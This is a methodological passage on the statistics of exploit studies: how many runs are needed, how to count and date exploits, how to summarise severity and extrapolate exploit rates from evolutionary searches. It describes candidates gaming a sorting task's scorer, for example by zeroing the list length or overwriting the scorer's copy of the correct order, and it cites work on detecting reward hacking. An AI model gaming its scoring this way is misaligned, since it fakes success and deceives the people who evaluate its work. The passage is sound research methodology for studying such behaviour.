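The uncertainty is a more serious problem. Barrero and colleagues ran three standard problems 100,000 times each and a fourth 5,000 times, then drew small random samples from these runs to imitate ordinary experiments. In one problem, about 13% of runs evolved a program that guided an artificial ant along a trail of food, and the effort calculated from all the runs was 490,000 evaluations. The estimates from smaller samples varied widely:

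| Runs in each sample | Range of most estimates of E |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0 to 1,500,000 |
| 200 | 200,000 to 800,000 |
| 500 | 300,000 to 700,000 |

An exploit rate of 13% would cause the same difficulty. Walker, Edwards and Messom (2007), in *Confidence Intervals for Computational Effort Comparisons*, report that an approximate 95% confidence interval is easy to produce, so there is little reason to omit it. In the invented data, the exploit rate at generation 22 could plausibly be between 1.8% and 16%, which puts the effort between about 57,000 and 540,000 evaluations. Even this range does not account for using the results to choose the generation in the formula.

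The estimate of E is least reliable when the success rate is close to 0 or 1, as Poli and Yilmaz warn, and it is infinite if no run finds an exploit. In *Reliability of performance measures in tree-based Genetic Programming*, Fernández Barrero recommends simpler measures, such as the success rate or the average number of evaluations to a solution. For exploits, the success rate at a stated budget is safer because an average over successful runs has the problem described above. E may still be useful as a rough summary, but only next to the full curve.

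### How many runs are enough?

If 30 runs find no exploit, the exploit rate could still be almost 10%. If the true rate were 10%, all 30 runs would miss the exploit with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Ruling out a rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 runs without an exploit, and ruling out 0.1% takes nearly 3,000.

Comparing two rates usually takes more runs than researchers expect. The table shows the number needed in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard two-sided test at the 5% level:

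| True exploit rates | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 62 |
| 10% and 20% | 199 |
| 5% and 10% | 435 |
| 1% and 3% | about 770 |

With 20 runs per arm, as in the invented data, an experiment would detect the difference between exploit rates of 10% and 30% only about a third of the time. The 100 runs per cell in the sorting experiment are enough to detect that difference, but not the difference between 10% and 20%. These calculations require the number of successful runs to follow a binomial distribution, which Fernández Barrero's thesis proves for evolutionary computation.

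The number of runs needed depends on the unknown exploit rate, so it can be hard to choose in advance. *A Statistical Analysis for Per-Instance Evaluation of Stochastic Optimizers* (Noori, Valiante and Rozada, 2025) proposes an algorithm that adjusts the number of runs until the measurement reaches a chosen accuracy. The stopping rule should depend on the accuracy and not on the result, because a researcher who keeps adding runs until the exploit rates at two budgets differ significantly will eventually find a significant difference even if the true rates are equal.

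### Counting runs, not candidates

Selection copies exploits, so treating candidates as independent makes an estimated exploit rate look far more precise than it is. Suppose 20 runs evaluate 10,000 candidates each, and an exploit spreads to 9,000 candidates in one run. The share of exploiting candidates is 9,000 out of 200,000, or 4.5%, and treating every candidate as independent would give a range of 4.4% to 4.6%. But the exploit was discovered only once in 20 runs, so the true rate per run could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 25%.

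Searches that exchange candidates, including islands within one search, count as one run because an exploit found in one can spread to the others. Runs that start from the same evolved population give independent evidence only about searches that start from that population.

Many runs on a few tasks are also weak evidence about other tasks. Zhao cites an analysis of AI agents' repeated attempts at the same tasks, in which 83% of the sets of attempts all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts had been independent. If exploits behave similarly, 30 runs on each of ten tasks give a good estimate of the exploit rate on those ten tasks, but for predicting the rate on an eleventh task, they are closer to ten observations than to 300.

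### When are two exploits the same?

Grouping exploits by the repair that stops them works only if the repairs are narrow. Suppose three programs in the sorting task cheat in different ways. One sets the list's length to zero directly, another does so through a loop, and the third overwrites the scoring program's copy of the correct order. If we compare their code, we count three exploits. A repair that protects the length stops the first two, so they count as one exploit and the total is two. A repair that moves all of the scoring program's memory out of reach stops all three, so the total is one.

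No count of exploits is correct in itself, but researchers can make theirs reproducible by using the narrowest repair that stops each exploit, publishing the repairs and applying the same set at every budget. Independent runs can find exploits of the same type, but researchers should count each type only once per run.

When a candidate sets off several exploit markers, only the first should count. Hazimeh and colleagues found that once a program triggers one bug, its later behaviour can set off detectors that it would not otherwise have triggered, so Magma ignores every detector after the first bug in an execution. In the sorting task, a program that corrupts the list's length could accidentally set off a second marker.

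The number of distinct exploits grows with the number of runs as well as with the budget of each run. To compare an arm of 20 runs with an arm of 100, a researcher can repeatedly draw 20 runs at random from the larger arm and average the number of distinct exploits across draws. Good–Turing estimates can suggest how likely another candidate is to reveal a new exploit, though they have weaknesses when applied to evolving populations.

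### Summarising severity

The worst exploit found is a poor summary of severity because it tends to be more severe when more exploits are found. Suppose that severity is spread evenly between 0 and 100 at every budget. The worst of three exploits then averages 75, and the worst of nine averages 90. The invented data have three exploits at the smallest budget and nine at the largest, so severity would seem to grow with budget even though its distribution had not changed.

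The median doesn't have this problem, so it is better for comparing budgets. But rare disasters barely affect it, so a paper should also report an upper percentile, such as the 90th, if there are enough exploits to estimate one. It takes 29 exploits to have a 95% chance that at least one is above the true 90th percentile. At an exploit rate of 45%, getting 29 exploits takes about 65 runs.

A paper should also state whether the summary covers all runs or only those with an exploit. If fewer than half of the runs return an exploit and the others lose nothing, the median loss over all runs is zero however bad the exploits are. The average loss over all runs combines frequency and severity. If the search in the example above returned every exploit it found, this average would rise from 7.5 to 22.5 between the smallest and largest budgets, entirely because exploits became more common.

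### Beyond the tested budget

The invented exploit rates of 20%, 33% and 47% fit two simple models that disagree strongly about longer runs. In one, the hazard stays flat at 0.19% per generation. In the other, 40% of runs can never find the exploit, and the rest have a hazard of about 0.4%:

| Generation | Invented data | Flat hazard | 40% of runs never find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 17% | 20% |
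| 200 | 33% | 31% | 33% |
| 400 | 47% | 53% | 48% |
| 4,000 | Not tested | 99.9% | 60% |

Sixty runs are too few to choose between these models, so the difference between 99.9% and 60% comes from the researcher's choice of curve.

Even a good fit to a much larger data set can give the wrong forecast. Wiser, Dolson and colleagues tested this in *The Boundedness Illusion* with Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves with mutations and earn extra processor time by performing logic tasks. They evolved ten populations for 200,000 generations and fitted two curves to each population's *fitness*, or expected rate of reproduction. One curve levelled off at a ceiling and the other kept rising ever more slowly. The curve with a ceiling fitted much better for all ten.

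They then took the most common program from each population and started ten new runs with it, each lasting another 200,000 generations. Of the 100 new runs, 17 exceeded the ceiling predicted for their population, and these came from five of the ten populations. The largest excess was in a population whose fitness had barely changed for over 100,000 generations before the extension. One of its descendants reached about 24 million times the predicted ceiling.

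The plateaus were misleading because progress in Avida comes partly in rare, large jumps. A program that evolves the ability to do a new task can double its fitness at once, and one that repeats the task in a loop can gain far more. An exploit that appears after a long wait would also produce a plateau followed by a jump.

Wiser and colleagues also argue on logical grounds that the ten different ceilings could not all be real limits. All ten populations descended from one ancestor through an unbroken chain of working programs, so each could in principle reach any fitness that another had reached. But doing so may take far longer than any experiment, and 83 of the 100 new runs stayed below their ceilings. For five of the ten populations, even the curve with a ceiling predicted more progress than the new runs made, so the forecasts were too high in some cases and too low in others.

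The strong statistical support for the ceilings may partly come from an error in the unit of analysis. Wiser and colleagues recorded data every 20 generations, which gives 10,000 points per run, and an ordinary curve fit treats these points as independent. Neighbouring points in a run are nearly identical, so there is much less evidence than the number of points suggests. Fitting exploit curves to every generation of a few runs has the same weakness.

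The study measured fitness, not exploits, and started each new run from one program instead of a whole population. It therefore doesn't show how often exploit rates rise after a plateau, but it does show that a close fit isn't enough to establish a limit. A better check is to fit the curve without the data from the largest budget and see how well it predicts the result at that budget.

Finding no exploits at a small budget is also weak evidence that a larger budget is safe. If 30 runs of 10,000 evaluations find no exploit, the true rate could still be 9.5% per run. With a flat hazard, a run ten times as long could then have up to a 63% chance of finding one. If the hazard rises during the run, the chance could be higher.

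### What a paper should report

Hazimeh and colleagues list five things that Klees and colleagues wanted every fuzzing evaluation to specify: the performance measure, the programs tested, the starting inputs, the length of each run and the number of runs. An exploit study needs equivalents of all five, plus enough detail about each run for others to recalculate its results. The simplest way to provide this is a table with one row per run, including runs that found nothing, that gives:

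- the task, random seed, starting population and version of the scoring program;
- the population size, generation limit and, if a language model writes the candidates, the model and token limit;
- the generations, evaluations and tokens used, and the reason the run stopped;
- the generation and evaluation number of the first exploit, or a blank if there was none;
- the type of each exploit found, and whether the run returned an exploit;
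- the proxy score and true score of the output, and the true score of the honest baseline.

The version of the scoring program matters because, as in the AlphaEvolve experiments, repairs can make later, longer searches look safer than they are.

The paper itself should explain how it detected exploits, how often the detector misses them or raises false alarms at each budget, and which runs it excluded and why. If no marker records when an exploit was discovered, the paper also needs a fixed rule for dating the discovery. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a good rule, which picks the earliest training step at which both the gap between proxy and true reward and the amount of shortcut behaviour pass set thresholds. It applies this rule with 12 pairs of thresholds chosen in advance and uses the most common date, or the earlier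 one if there is a tie. Five of its authors then checked the dates without knowing which ones the rule had chosen.
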